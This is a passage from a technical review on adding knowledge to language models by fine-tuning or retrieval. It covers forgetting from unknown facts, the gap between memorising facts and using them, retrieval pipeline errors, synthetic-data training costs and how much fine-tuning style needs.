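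Dang and colleagues varied the share of unknown facts within one attribute. When they kept the remaining known examples, accuracy fell slowly at first and steeply only once most of the facts were unknown. When they removed the known examples, even a few unknown facts did serious harm. Twenty new products might therefore do more damage if the training data includes no familiar ones.

The researchers also measured how much attention the model paid to a person's name as it began its answer. Training on unknown facts reduced this attention, and larger reductions generally went with larger losses of accuracy. Penalising changes in the attention layers' outputs considerably reduced the damage. On real questions drawn from Wikipedia data, however, it did so even though attention to the names fell further, so reduced attention explains at most part of the damage.

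The damage spread mainly to questions with similar wording. After the model was trained on unknown facts in one reasoning task, its performance on that task fell by 25.6%. It fell by 16.6% on questions with nearly the same words but a different meaning (for example, whether a birth year is even instead of odd), and by 6.7% on questions with the same meaning in different words.

Changing the order of the training data can undo much of the harm. Dang and colleagues trained a model on only unknown facts for the first 80% of its training data and on known facts for the last 20%. Its accuracy approached that of a model trained only on known facts, and was higher than that of a model given the same examples in random order. The people in the test did not appear in those final examples, so the model must have kept the facts about them but lost the ability to retrieve those facts. Kaplan and colleagues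 say that some of the forgetting in their experiments may also be a failure of recall.

Continued pretraining does not reliably avoid the problem. Dang and colleagues joined the unknown questions and answers into plain text and trained on it with the ordinary next-token loss. The harm was mild in a short run, but with ten times as much data, accuracy on birth years was 13%, compared with 82% when the training text contained only known facts.

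### Facts a model can recite but not use

In *FineTuneBench*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) showed that a model can recall the answers to its training questions without learning the underlying facts. They used the commercial fine-tuning services of OpenAI and Google to teach five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, facts about recent news and invented people. The OpenAI models memorised their training questions almost perfectly after 30 epochs, but did worse when the researchers reworded the questions, and much worse when a question needed a further step. Training on the weights of two invented people did not make any of the five models better at identifying the heavier one. All five also failed when the researchers changed the year in a news question to a future one, where the model should have declined to answer.

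Average accuracy on the altered questions was 37% for new knowledge and 19% for updates to old knowledge, such as a change in a medical guideline. The averages include the two Gemini models, which barely memorised anything. Wu and colleagues kept each service's default learning rate, and Zhao and colleagues later taught the same Gemini generation small sets of invented facts with much more success, so the default settings may partly explain the poor Gemini results. All five models are now old, and the averages are a poor guide to current services.

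Zhao and colleagues also found this gap between reciting facts and using them in their reasoning tests. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) later examined it more closely in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, and call it the Knowing–Using Gap. They fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on biomedical facts, almost all of which were new to the models. Two of these facts were that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. They then asked the models a question that combined both facts: which drug targets the genes that are expressed in the embryo?

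The gap has two measures:

$$\Delta A = A_{\text{mem}} - A_{\text{gen}}, \qquad \Delta T = T_{\text{gen}} - T_{\text{mem}}$$

After training on 1,000 facts, six models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters recalled about 99% of the facts but answered only 8 to 18% of the questions that required combining them. When Dai and colleagues instead taught a model only the facts needed for one question, it answered 30 to 61% of such questions correctly by the end of training, typically two to six epochs after it had memorised the facts. That delay is averaged only over the questions the model eventually answered correctly.

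The models did far better, at 77 to 87%, when asked to name the one protein that carries two different drugs. But that protein is also the answer to each memorised question, so a model could answer correctly by repeating what it had learnt.

To find out why the joined questions failed, Dai and colleagues used a technique they call self-patching. They run the model on a question it gets wrong and record its internal representation of the starting entity (the word "embryo" in the example) at one layer. They then rerun the question, replace that word's representation at another layer with the recorded one, and let the model finish. If the answer is now right, the model already contained the information it needed. Repeating this for every pair of layers shows which layers hold the information and which could use it.

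Patching rarely helps before the model has memorised the facts. Around the time it memorises them, patching between certain pairs of layers begins to produce the right answer. Among the runs that eventually succeeded without patching, 73% for Llama and 63% for Qwen had such a pair as soon as the model had memorised the facts, when the unpatched model still answered only 12% and 5%. Patching worked best when it moved representations from early or late layers to the middle ones. Dai and colleagues conclude that multi-step reasoning happens in the middle layers, and that fine-tuning often stores facts where this reasoning cannot use them. Once the model can recite the facts, the training loss is close to zero, so further training does little to move them.

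With 1,000 facts in the largest Qwen model, patching raised accuracy on the joined questions from 12% to 50%. The 50% is an upper limit, because it counts a question as solved if any pair of layers gives the right answer, and finding that pair requires knowing the answer. As a control, Dai and colleagues inserted the representation from an unrelated question, which reached 19%. But the control varied only one layer instead of two, so it had many fewer combinations to try, and the comparison favours self-patching. When they took the representation from the prompt on which the model had memorised the fact, the same pairs of layers tended to help. This is better evidence, because it would be unlikely if the successes were luck.

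A simpler intervention, asking the largest Qwen model to write out two steps of reasoning, also raised its accuracy considerably, to 39%. The model can then write out the intermediate fact and use it as input for the next step, so the fact no longer has to pass through the right layers at the right time.

Dai and colleagues turned their diagnosis into a training method. It adds to the ordinary loss a penalty for the distance between two layers' representations of the starting entity:

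$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T}\frac{\lVert h_i^{\text{mid}} - \mathrm{sg}(h_i^{\text{late}})\rVert^2}{\lVert h_i^{\text{late}}\rVert^2}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual loss on the answer, $T$ is the set of tokens that name the entity, and $h_i$ is the representation of token $i$ at a layer halfway or three quarters of the way through the model. The symbol sg means that training treats the late representation as a fixed target, so that only the middle one moves. The researchers also use the name self-distillation, but their method aligns two layers within one model, whereas the method of Kaplan and colleagues keeps a model's predictions close to those of an earlier copy.

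Memorisation stayed almost intact, and accuracy on joined questions rose from 9.6% to 18.7% in a Qwen model and from 13.2% to 15.7% in a Llama model, each with 3 billion parameters. Both models still got more than four fifths of these questions wrong. The Qwen model had reached 29% when asked to write out its steps, with no change to its training.

### Choosing what goes into the training data

A developer who fine-tunes only for format may teach new facts by accident. Kaplan and colleagues looked for this in Alpaca, a widely used collection of instructions and replies that includes facts only in passing. They trained the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples and tracked 229 facts it had known well. Accuracy on these facts began at 82%, reached 87% after three epochs and ended at 79.5% after five. It ended at 85% with self-distillation and 86% with attention-only training.

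Reply quality hardly suffered. After four epochs, a judge model's preference score against reference answers was 50.5% for ordinary fine-tuning, 52.3% for self-distillation and 47.2% for attention-only training, up from about 39% before training. The first two are too close to rank, since scores varied by a point or two between identical tests. Stopping a run early would also have protected the facts, but it was hard to tell when to stop from the replies alone. Ordinary fine-tuning got its best preference score at the fourth epoch, when accuracy on the old facts had already dropped to 80%.

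When a dataset is meant to teach format, it is safest to leave out facts that the model can't already recall. A developer can find these by testing the model on each factual question several times before training and removing the questions it never answers correctly. Facts it gets right only some of the time can stay, because training on only the most familiar facts made recall of the less familiar ones worse.

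The retailer's sample replies in house style will contain many prices. If a reply includes the oak desk's price of €240 and the customer's question does not, training pushes the model to produce €240 from memory. Putting the current price in the prompt of each training example lets the model copy it and learn only the style. This also matches how the assistant will work if it retrieves its prices.

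Some facts may still have to go into the weights. The developer should then mix them with known facts of the same kind, save some known facts for the end of training, and add a penalty such as self-distillation if the old knowledge is valuable. Tests after training should focus on old facts that resemble the new ones in name and wording. If the retailer teaches its assistant about a new range of sofas, it should test the assistant on the old sofas, because the assistant could answer every question about capital cities correctly and still have become worse at answering questions about the rest of the catalogue.

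## When should facts be retrieved, and when can they be trained in?

Retrieval leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a retailer that looks up its prices avoids the risk that training on new facts will damage the model's knowledge of old ones. Retrieval can also fail, usually before the language model generates any text. Even so, early comparisons favoured retrieval by a wide margin. More recent work shows that a model can learn a small collection of documents well enough to beat a good retrieval system, provided it trains on a very large amount of synthetic text about them.

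### The steps of a retrieval pipeline

The developer first splits the documents into passages, often of a few hundred tokens each. An embedding model then turns the passages into vectors for an index, and the system matches each question against them much as Lewis and colleagues' system did. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, write the remaining steps compactly. With $q$ for the question, $b$ for a passage and $\mathcal{M}_e$ for the embedding model, the match score and the final prompt are

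$$s(q,b) = \mathcal{M}_e(q)\cdot\mathcal{M}_e(b), \qquad \tilde{q} = b_1 \,\|\, b_2 \,\|\, \cdots \,\|\, b_K \,\|\, q$$

where $b_1, \dots, b_K$ are the $K$ passages with the highest scores and $\|$ joins pieces of text. The language model then answers $\tilde{q}$ instead of $q$. Many systems add a reranker before the prompt is put together. This is a slower model that reads the question alongside each candidate passage and keeps only the best few.

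Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a retrieval pipeline and traced its mistakes to the steps that caused them. Splitting documents into passages can separate a sentence from the name it refers to. For example, when the question was why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, the search missed the passage with the answer because it referred only to "the country" and so received a low score.

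Retrieval often fails when a question has two parts. For a question about the financing of two companies, the search returned passages about only one. Reranking can also discard a passage that the search found. For a question about which of two defendants received the longer sentence, the reranker dropped the passage about the eight-year sentence, and the system named the defendant who got four years.

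The model can also misuse the passages it receives. In one example, the model was asked how much a company had raised in December 2018. The documents did not mention this, but the model replied that the company had raised nothing.

A judge model marked 27% of the answers to about 3,100 English questions on finance, law and medicine as wrong. The researchers checked a sample by hand and confirmed 377 errors, of which they traced 43% to fetching, 25% to answering, 20% to splitting and 12% to reranking. Their automatic classifier matched their choice of step only 57.8% of the time and attributed errors to the answering model more often than they did, but it still placed about two thirds of all errors before the answering step.

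Leung and colleagues split the text at sentence boundaries instead of at a fixed length, and passed more passages to the model. These simple repairs raised the share of correct answers from 73.3% to 82.8%. More than half of the remaining errors came from the answering step.

Retrieving too many passages can make answers worse. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that retrieving more passages keeps raising the chance that the prompt contains the right one, but answer quality peaks at a moderate number and then declines. Ovadia and colleagues tried up to five passages and found no number that was reliably best.

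For the furniture retailer, the easiest precaution is probably to write the product's name into every passage. A line in a manual that gives the maximum load of "this shelf" doesn't help someone searching for a particular shelf.

### Why retrieval became the default

Ovadia and colleagues compared retrieval with continued pretraining on three models of about 7 billion parameters. Their cleanest test used 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the models' training data ended. Mistral 7B answered 48.1% correctly on its own, 50.4% after continued pretraining on the relevant Wikipedia passages, and 87.5% with retrieval. Llama 2 fell from 35.3% to 21.9% after continued pretraining, and reached 58.5% with retrieval.

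Ovadia and colleagues then had GPT-4 paraphrase each passage up to ten times and trained the models on the paraphrases as well. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of paraphrases in all three models. With ten, Mistral reached 58.8% and Llama 2 39.2%. They concluded that a model must be trained on many wordings of a new fact to learn it. Even with ten paraphrases, training scored far below retrieval, but the test suited retrieval unusually well because GPT-4 had written each question from a single passage in the collection.

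Facts about obscure people and places should be harder to train in, since a model has rarely seen them. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2024), in *Fine Tuning vs. Retrieval Augmented Generation for Less Popular Knowledge*, tested twelve models on short questions about such facts, such as which city a little-known person was born in. They fine-tuned the models on synthetic questions and answers from the relevant Wikipedia summaries.

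On one set of about 14,000 questions, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 32.5% before fine-tuning and 32.8% after. With retrieval and no fine-tuning, it scored 81.3%, assuming an ideal search that always returns the summary of the right page. With one of the two best real search methods, which ranked that summary first for only 59% of the questions, its score dropped to 61.5%, still nearly twice the fine-tuned score. Obscure entities were easier for the real search methods to find than most well-known ones, probably because fewer misleading documents mention them.

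Fine-tuning could also reduce a model's accuracy with retrieval. When Soudani and colleagues fully fine-tuned a model with 1.6 billion parameters, its accuracy with retrieval fell from 76% to 32.5%. Training a small set of added weights instead raised it to 82%, but this method gave mixed results in the larger models. In Ovadia and colleagues' test on recent events, every fine-tuned model did worse with retrieval than the original model did.

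Both studies gave training a rather weak test. Ovadia and colleagues used at most ten paraphrases, and Soudani and colleagues' synthetic answers were only a few words long. Later work suggests that each choice greatly reduced the accuracy training achieved.

### Questions that join several facts

Retrieval might lose its advantage when an answer depends on more than one fact, because the search has to find all of them. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, built a test of over 10,000 such questions. They split Wikipedia's accounts of 2024 events in the United States into 200-token pieces and had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 each write two four-option multiple-choice questions about every piece. They tested three models with about 7 billion parameters, whose pretraining data ended before 2024.

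The unaltered models scored 28–33%, little better than guessing. Continued pretraining on the articles raised scores to 32–39%, retrieval to 65–75%, and supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers to 81–88%.

The last result is weaker evidence for training than it looks. The fine-tuned models were trained on questions generated by DeepSeek and tested on questions generated by GPT-4 about the same events, so some test questions may have closely resembled training questions. The fine-tuned models also had an extra component trained to choose among the answer options, which the other models lacked.

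Yang and colleagues ran the same comparison on eight-option school science questions, training on 90% of the data and testing on the rest. Fine-tuning raised scores from 34–46% to 78–87%. The test questions were not in the training data, so much of that gain presumably came from learning how to take the test.

Yang and colleagues trained only small additions to the attention layers, and Kaplan and colleagues had found that training attention alone taught a model almost no new facts. This limited training may explain why continued pretraining did so badly, but it also makes it less likely that the fine-tuned models stored thousands of new events. Each question came from one 200-token piece, so a single passage held everything needed to answer it. The study therefore provides little evidence about combining facts from different documents.

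### A training recipe that passes retrieval

Longer and more varied synthetic text narrows the gap with retrieval. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes continued pretraining on text from EntiGraph, which uses a language model to pick out the people, places and ideas in a document and write new texts about how they relate. On a small collection, this raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 39.5% to 56.2%, over 80% of the improvement from retrieval.

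In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) went further and outperformed retrieval. Their main benchmark, QuALITY, has 4,609 multiple-choice questions about 265 long texts, mostly fiction. Their strong retrieval baseline fetched 128 passages, reranked them with an 8-billion-parameter model and put the best eight in the prompt.

They first tested four existing kinds of synthetic data, with up to 700 million tokens. One was questions with explained answers. The other three were documents: plain rephrasings, EntiGraph texts, and Active Reading texts, for which a model proposes ways to study a document and then rewrites it accordingly. Performance levelled off with all four, and the best remained 4.6% behind retrieval in relative terms.

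When a 70-billion-parameter model generated the training data instead of an 8-billion-parameter one, performance improved by 4.5% on average for training on documents but barely changed for training on questions.

Synthetic Mixed Training combines questions and Active Reading documents in equal parts, along with 10% ordinary web text as replay to limit forgetting. Accuracy kept rising up to 700 million tokens of this mixture. Llama 3.1 8B trained this way reached 67.0% on QuaLITY without seeing the texts, a relative gain of 2.6% over the 65.3% that the untrained model scored with retrieval.

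Han and colleagues then added Focal Rewriting, which prompts the generator to focus on one question as it rewrites a document. Without such a prompt, the rewritten documents vary in style but repeat the same topics. Focal Rewriting raised accuracy to 68.2%, a relative gain of 4.4% over retrieval.

The researchers repeated the comparison with Qwen3 8B and with two more benchmarks. LongHealth asks about patient records, and FinanceBench about company reports.

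| Benchmark | Model | Retrieval only | Training only | Training and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuaLITY | Llama | 65.3% | 68.2% | 69.7% |
| QuaLITY | Qwen | 69.2% | 70.1% | 73.6% |
| LongHealth | Llama | 70.0% | 71.2% | 80.3% |
| LongHealth | Qwen | 73.7% | 76.7% | 82.3% |
| FinanceBench | Llama | 48.0% | 52.6% | 54.3% |
| FinanceBench | Qwen | 58.8% | 55.5% | 60.2% |

Training beat retrieval in five of the six settings, with an average relative gain of 2.6% across all six. Some margins are small. FinanceBench has only 150 questions and LongHealth 400, so Llama's 1.2-point lead on LongHealth is about five questions.

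Combining training with retrieval worked best in every setting, with a relative gain of 9.1% over retrieval alone. Adding retrieval to the trained model improved it by 1.5 to 9.1 points across settings, so training had not made the documents redundant. The main result needs qualifying, however, because the retrieval baseline used the original model, which had not practised on thousands of explained answers. A fairer comparison would pair retrieval with a model that had the same practice at answering questions but no exposure to the documents.

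Combining fine-tuning with retrieval improved results here, whereas in the earlier studies fine-tuning often made retrieval less useful. The difference may be due to training on explained answers, which maintains the model's ability to reason towards an answer. Ovadia and colleagues trained on plain passages instead.

### What the questions teach and what the documents teach

Han and colleagues propose that questions with answers mainly teach the model how to recall facts and reason with them, a skill that carries over from one subject to another, while documents mainly supply the facts.

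They tested this by training one model on documents about the QuaLITY stories together with questions about LongHealth's patient records, which contain nothing about the stories. It learnt more from a given amount of QuaLITY text than a model trained on the QuaLITY documents alone, so the medical questions must have taught it something other than the content of the stories. A model whose questions and documents both came from QuaLITY did better still, so questions about the stories also teach some of their content.

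The researchers looked for the same division in the training signal. For any piece of text, the gradient is the direction in which training on it would push the weights, and the cosine similarity of two gradients

$$\cos(g_1, g_2) = \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1\rVert\,\lVert g_2\rVert}$$

is 1 when they push the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. In a small Qwen model, story questions and medical questions had a similarity of at least 0.94. Questions and documents about the same stories had at most 0.26. The type of text influenced the direction of training far more than its subject did. That agrees with the proposal, although a shared layout of question, explanation and answer could produce some of the similarity by itself.

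Mixing the three kinds of documents gave almost no benefit, which also fits this account if they all do the same job. The finding that synthetic answers worked poorly without explanations fits too, because a model that practises only on short answers gets no practice at working its way to a fact. This resembles the gap that Dai and colleagues measured between knowing a fact and using it.

This evidence doesn't prove that the medical questions taught recall in particular. Training on documents alone could weaken an assistant's tendency to reason before answering, and the test prompts relied on this tendency because they asked for an explanation followed by a choice. Questions on any subject might have preserved that tendency. Adding general reasoning exercises that require no factual recall would help separate the two explanations.

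### What the training costs

The 265 QuaLITY texts average about 6,000 tokens each, or roughly 1.59 million in total. Han and colleagues estimated how many synthetic tokens Qwen3 models of four sizes would need to match retrieval. The token counts and computing costs below follow from those multiples. The costs use the paper's own approximation for a model with $N$ parameters that trains on $D$ tokens from a generator with $M$ parameters:

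$$C \approx 2MD + 6ND$$

The term $2MD$ covers writing the synthetic text and $6ND$ covers training on it. The generator here has 70 billion parameters.

| Model size | Synthetic tokens per original token | Synthetic tokens | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 102 | 162 million | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| 8 billion | 142 | 226 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| 4 billion | 177 | 281 million | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ |
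| 1.7 billion | 813 | 1.29 billion | 19.4 × 10¹⁹ |

Larger models learn more from each token, so they need less text. The smallest model needs eight times as much text as the largest, and writing that text takes nearly all the computing, so teaching the smallest model would take over five times as much computing. A developer who picks a small model to save money on every answer would lose part of that saving on teaching it.

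These multiples are extrapolations. The researchers trained the four models on at most 88 million tokens, about 55 times the original text, and fitted a curve of the form

$$A(D) = a + b\log D$$

where $A$ is accuracy, so that each doubling of the data adds the same number of points. They then read off where the curve reaches the accuracy of retrieval. For the 14-billion-parameter model that point is nearly twice the largest run, and for the smallest model it is almost fifteen times.

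Extrapolating this far magnifies small errors in the slope. If the smallest model's accuracy rose just 20% more slowly beyond 88 million tokens than the curve predicts, the model would need about 2.5 billion tokens instead of 1.29 billion. Llama's steady improvement up to 700 million tokens gives some support to the curves for models of about Llama's size, but not for one with 1.7 billion parameters.

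The cost is modest in absolute terms. Han and colleagues estimate that their most expensive run, which trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 700 million tokens, would take 18.5 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor running at peak speed with no overhead. Real training is slower, but even at a tenth of that speed, the run would cost about $370 at the $2 per processor-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assumed for Olmo 3. Staff time and testing would probably cost more, and the developer has to pay for all of it again when the documents change substantially.

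### Conditions that favour each method

How often facts change usually determines whether to retrieve them or train them in. Updates to an index take effect at once, whereas updating a trained model requires another round of training and another check for damage to its earlier knowledge. That rules out training for the retailer's weekly prices, but its assembly manuals might stay the same for years, so they could be considered for training.

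Retrieval is also the safer choice when answers need a source. The system can show the passage it used, so a customer or lawyer can check it. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Memorize or to Retrieve* that knowledge stored in a model's weights is expensive to update and hard to trace to its origin.

Facts are also harder to delete once they are trained in. If the retailer has to remove a customer's records, it can delete them from the index, but once a model has trained on them, the dependable remedy is to return to an earlier copy of the weights and retrain without those records. Editing the weights directly is not a general substitute, because knowledge editing is limited to single, self-contained facts, according to *RING* (2026).

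Facts are easier to train in when they come from a small collection of documents. In *Data Quality over Capacity*, Figuerola Hurtado (2026) added weights to a model and trained them on questions about 15 documents. The trained model answered 84% of the held-out questions correctly, compared with 59% for a simple keyword-based retrieval system. The scoring favoured the trained model's short answers, and each result comes from a single run. As the collection grew from 25 to 50 documents, accuracy fell from 71% to 50%, and doubling the number of added weights brought it back only to 64%.

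Full training can store more facts, but more facts require more training text. FinanceBench has about 22 million tokens of source documents. If the ratio of 142 synthetic tokens per source token for an 8-billion-parameter model also applied there, matching retrieval would take about 3.1 billion synthetic tokens.

Retrieval makes it easier to add documents, because each one needs only a few new vectors. Singh and colleagues trained models with up to 3 billion parameters and found that retrieval typically achieved 91% of its largest gain once the collection held one token per model parameter. They used general benchmarks and web text, in which many documents can help with the same question. But in a company's manuals, often only one page has the answer, and leaving it out makes the question unanswerable. The same study found that retrieving text from a model's own pretraining data gave 72 to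 92% of the gain from retrieving unseen text, so retrieval can be useful even for facts that were in the training data.

High query volume favours training, because retrieval adds computation to every question. The following rough estimate of the break-even point uses unsourced assumptions. Suppose a system inserts eight passages of 250 tokens and an 8-billion-parameter model reads them, at about two operations per parameter per token. That adds $3.2\times10^{13}$ operations to each question. Han and colleagues' largest run took about $1.3\times10^{20}$ operations, so training would use less computation than retrieval after about 4 million questions. If an equally large reranker also reads 128 candidates per question, the break-even point drops to about 240,000 questions.

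Whether training recovers its cost depends on how many questions arrive between changes to the documents. A shop that gets 10,000 questions a week would need about 24 weeks to recover the cost of training, even compared with the retrieval system that uses the heavy reranker, and its price list would have changed 24 times by then.

Neither retrieval nor training is reliable for reasoning across many documents. Finding which supplier's furniture draws the most complaints about missing screws could require thousands of records, which would not fit in eight retrieved passages. Training on the records would not be dependable either, since Dai and colleagues' models usually failed to combine the 1,000 facts they had memorised. Han and colleagues generated their synthetic text from one document at a time, so their gains do not show that a model can connect documents.

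A question that needs a count or a total should be answered with a database query. If a question needs a few facts from different places, the model should search several times, with each result added to the prompt before the next search. A developer can train a model to search this way.

For stable documents that many customers ask about, such as its manuals, the retailer could both train the assistant on them and keep them in the index. This combination scored highest in all six of Han and colleagues' settings. Its gains over retrieval alone ranged from 1.4 to 10.3 points, so the retailer should first try fixing how it splits and searches its documents, which gained Leung and colleagues 9.5 points without any training.

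## How much fine-tuning do format and style need?

The furniture retailer has put its prices and manuals in a searchable index, but it still has to make its assistant write in the house style. A few hundred good examples are usually enough, and sometimes a prompt will do. The best-known evidence for light tuning comes from measuring how much people liked a model's replies. Later studies used tests with right answers and found that more examples continue to help when the target is more than format.

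### LIMA's thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues chose their 1,000 examples so that the requests varied widely while the replies shared one style, that of a helpful assistant. They took 400 questions with answers from the Stack Exchange network of advice sites, 200 articles from wikiHow, and 150 story ideas with replies from Reddit. They wrote another 200 examples themselves and drew the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They limited the Stack Exchange answers to highly rated ones of 1,200 to 4,096 characters, and dropped any that used the first person or mentioned other answers.

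They then compared the tuned model, LIMA, with five others on 300 prompts. Crowd workers saw two replies and picked the better one or called a tie. Workers rated LIMA's reply at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, the figure was 65%. Workers also tended to prefer LIMA to the same base model fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

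Smaller experiments suggested that quality and variety matter more than quantity. A 7-billion-parameter model scored half a point higher on a six-point helpfulness scale when it was trained on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers filtered for quality and style instead of unfiltered ones. Using up to 16 times as many filtered answers made no difference. LIMA's training data initially included no conversations, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in test chats. After the researchers added 30 sample conversations to the training data, it failed on 1 of 46.

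The 43% includes ties, so workers preferred GPT-4's reply in the other 57% of cases. They judged which reply was better, and no one scored the replies against an answer key. Most of the competing models also had different pretraining. The Alpaca comparison used the same base model, but its examples differed in quality as well as number. LIMA showed that a strong base model needs few examples to write replies that people like, but it couldn't show whether more examples would have made the model better at mathematics, for instance.

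### Why a few examples can be enough

Suppose, as a simplification, that a base model first picks a style $s$ and then writes a reply in it:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_s p(s \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, s)$$

If the instruction "reply in at most three calm sentences" reliably produces the house style, the model can already write in it. Fine-tuning only has to raise $p(s \mid x)$, the probability that the model uses this style $s$ for a question $x$ without the instruction. Much the same change works for every question, so an example about desks also helps with questions about delivery. But the model can't learn the pine desk's price from an example that gives the oak desk's price.

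Each reply also provides a lot of evidence about style. Suppose the house style starts with odds of 1 to 1,000, and a typical sample reply is 16 times as likely under it as under the alternatives. An ideal learner would multiply the odds by 16 for each reply, so three replies would bring them to about 4 to 1. Fine-tuning needs more examples than an ideal learner would, but it benefits from the same repetition.

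Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, make a more general argument. When training keeps a model close to the base model $p_0$, they describe the ideal result as

$$q^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left[-\frac{E(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

Here $E$ is low for replies that the training favours, $\beta$ sets how strongly the model stays near $p_0$, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies the probabilities that the base model already assigns. A style the base model often uses needs only a small factor, whereas a reply with almost no probability needs an enormous one, and no factor can raise a probability of zero.

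Language models give nearly every string of tokens some tiny probability, so Li and Liu ask what a model can produce in a realistic number of attempts. They expect much format control, style and instruction following to take only a few. Other answers appear only after many attempts, and training can make these common too, which looks like a new ability on a benchmark. Still others require a long series of unlikely steps. Their position paper offers no single way to measure the boundaries between these groups.

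### Where more examples keep helping

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tests with checkable answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or questions that join two facts. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

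where $b$ is a constant fitted to the results. The pattern was less regular for instruction following than for the other tasks.

GPT-4o sorted the wrong answers of two Llama 3 models by type of error. Formatting errors largely stopped falling after 100 training examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the training set grew.

Another of their experiments shows that preference judgments can mislead. Llama 3 8B solved 14.7% of the problems in GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, after training on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and 46.5% after training on 1,000 mathematics examples. Yet GPT-4o, following LIMA's judging instructions, rated the LIMA-trained model's answer better in 84.4% of cases and the mathematics-trained model's answer better in only 0.24%.

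As Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge, the models may have learnt to apply reasoning they already had, so rising accuracy doesn't prove that fine-tuning created the ability. Either way, a developer who fine-tunes on a hundred examples may get the right layout for worked solutions but still get many wrong answers.

They also tested whether post-training helps a model use new knowledge. They collected 100 news events from after the base model's training data ended and wrote a question about each that needed one further step, such as naming the father of the singer with the most streamed song of 2023. One model had first been trained on multi-step questions without recent news. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

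| Model | No new information | Fine-tuned on the events | Event in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12 | 37 | 34 |
| Model with practice | 27 | 55 | 71 |

Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that practice helps a model learn new facts and use them. The second column gives little support for the claim about fine-tuning, because the practised model started 15 points ahead and finished 18 ahead. Its lead grew from 15 points to 37 when the event was in the prompt. Part of that increase may come from general skill at answering questions, since training the base model on LIMA's examples raised its score with the event in the prompt from 34 to 48.

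### What a change of wording can capture

How much of a chat model's training comes down to word choice? Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure it. At each position, a model turns the text so far into a vector $h$, and its output layer $W$ turns that vector into a score for every possible next token. They froze everything that computes $h$ in a base model and trained only a correction $\Delta W$, so that the scores

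$$(W + \Delta W)\,h$$

gave predictions as close as possible to those of the finished chat model. The correction can make a reply start with "To find" instead of a heading, but it can't change how the model combines the words before it. They call what it captures superficial knowledge.

The table gives their results for LLaMA2, in per cent. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and the score counts answers that are both true and informative. "Harmful replies" is the share of replies to harmful requests that a judge model gave the worst possible rating. "Prompt only" refers to URIAL, a prompt with a few sample answers.

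| Test | Size | Base | Prompt only | LIMA's examples | Output layer | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7B | 3.7 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 14.0 | 23.0 |
| Mathematics | 13B | 6.6 | 17.7 | 11.4 | 22.6 | 32.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 7B | 34 | 41 | 42 | 66 | 68 |
| TruthfulQA | 13B | 23 | 50 | 51 | 55 | 71 |
| Harmful replies | 7B | 66 | 7 | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful replies | 13B | 80 | 5 | 82 | 0 | 0 |

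Changing the output layer gave 58% of the chat models' gain in mathematics and 78% of their gain on TruthfulQA. It gave only about a quarter of the mathematics gain in a Mistral model and somewhat over a third in a Qwen model.

On one bakery problem, for example, the corrected model laid out its working in orderly steps and got the cost of each item right, but then added $204, $160 and $330 and got $894. The chat model got the correct total of $694.

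The base and chat models differed most in the first ten or so tokens of a reply, and the correction removed nearly all of that difference. This fits the idea that the opening of a reply sets its style. If a reply opens with "To find the total cost", for example, a base model will tend to continue in that style.

The safety result is narrow because Chen and colleagues trained and tested the correction on questions from the same datasets, including one of openly harmful requests. A model can refuse such requests with a fixed pattern of wording, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle less obviously harmful ones. The refusals were also fragile, since fine-tuning the 7B chat model on ordinary Alpaca data raised its rate of harmful replies from zero to 20%.

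Fine-tuning on LIMA's examples made both LLaMA2 models slightly or considerably more harmful. Only 13 of the 1,000 examples involved malicious or toxic requests, so the training mostly taught the models to do what users asked.

### Measuring adaptation in bits

These disputes partly concern what counts as a small change. Vergara-Browne and colleagues adapted their program-length measure from algorithmic information theory, which defines the complexity of a string as the length of the shortest program that prints it. A task $T$ has inputs $x$ drawn from a distribution $p$ and a function $S$ that scores the answers. Without a pretrained model, its complexity at target score $\delta$ is

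$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\, \mathrm{len}(P) : \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[S(x, P(x))] \ge \delta \,\}$$

The information that a model $\theta$ holds about the task is the length it saves:

$$I(T_\delta; \theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$$

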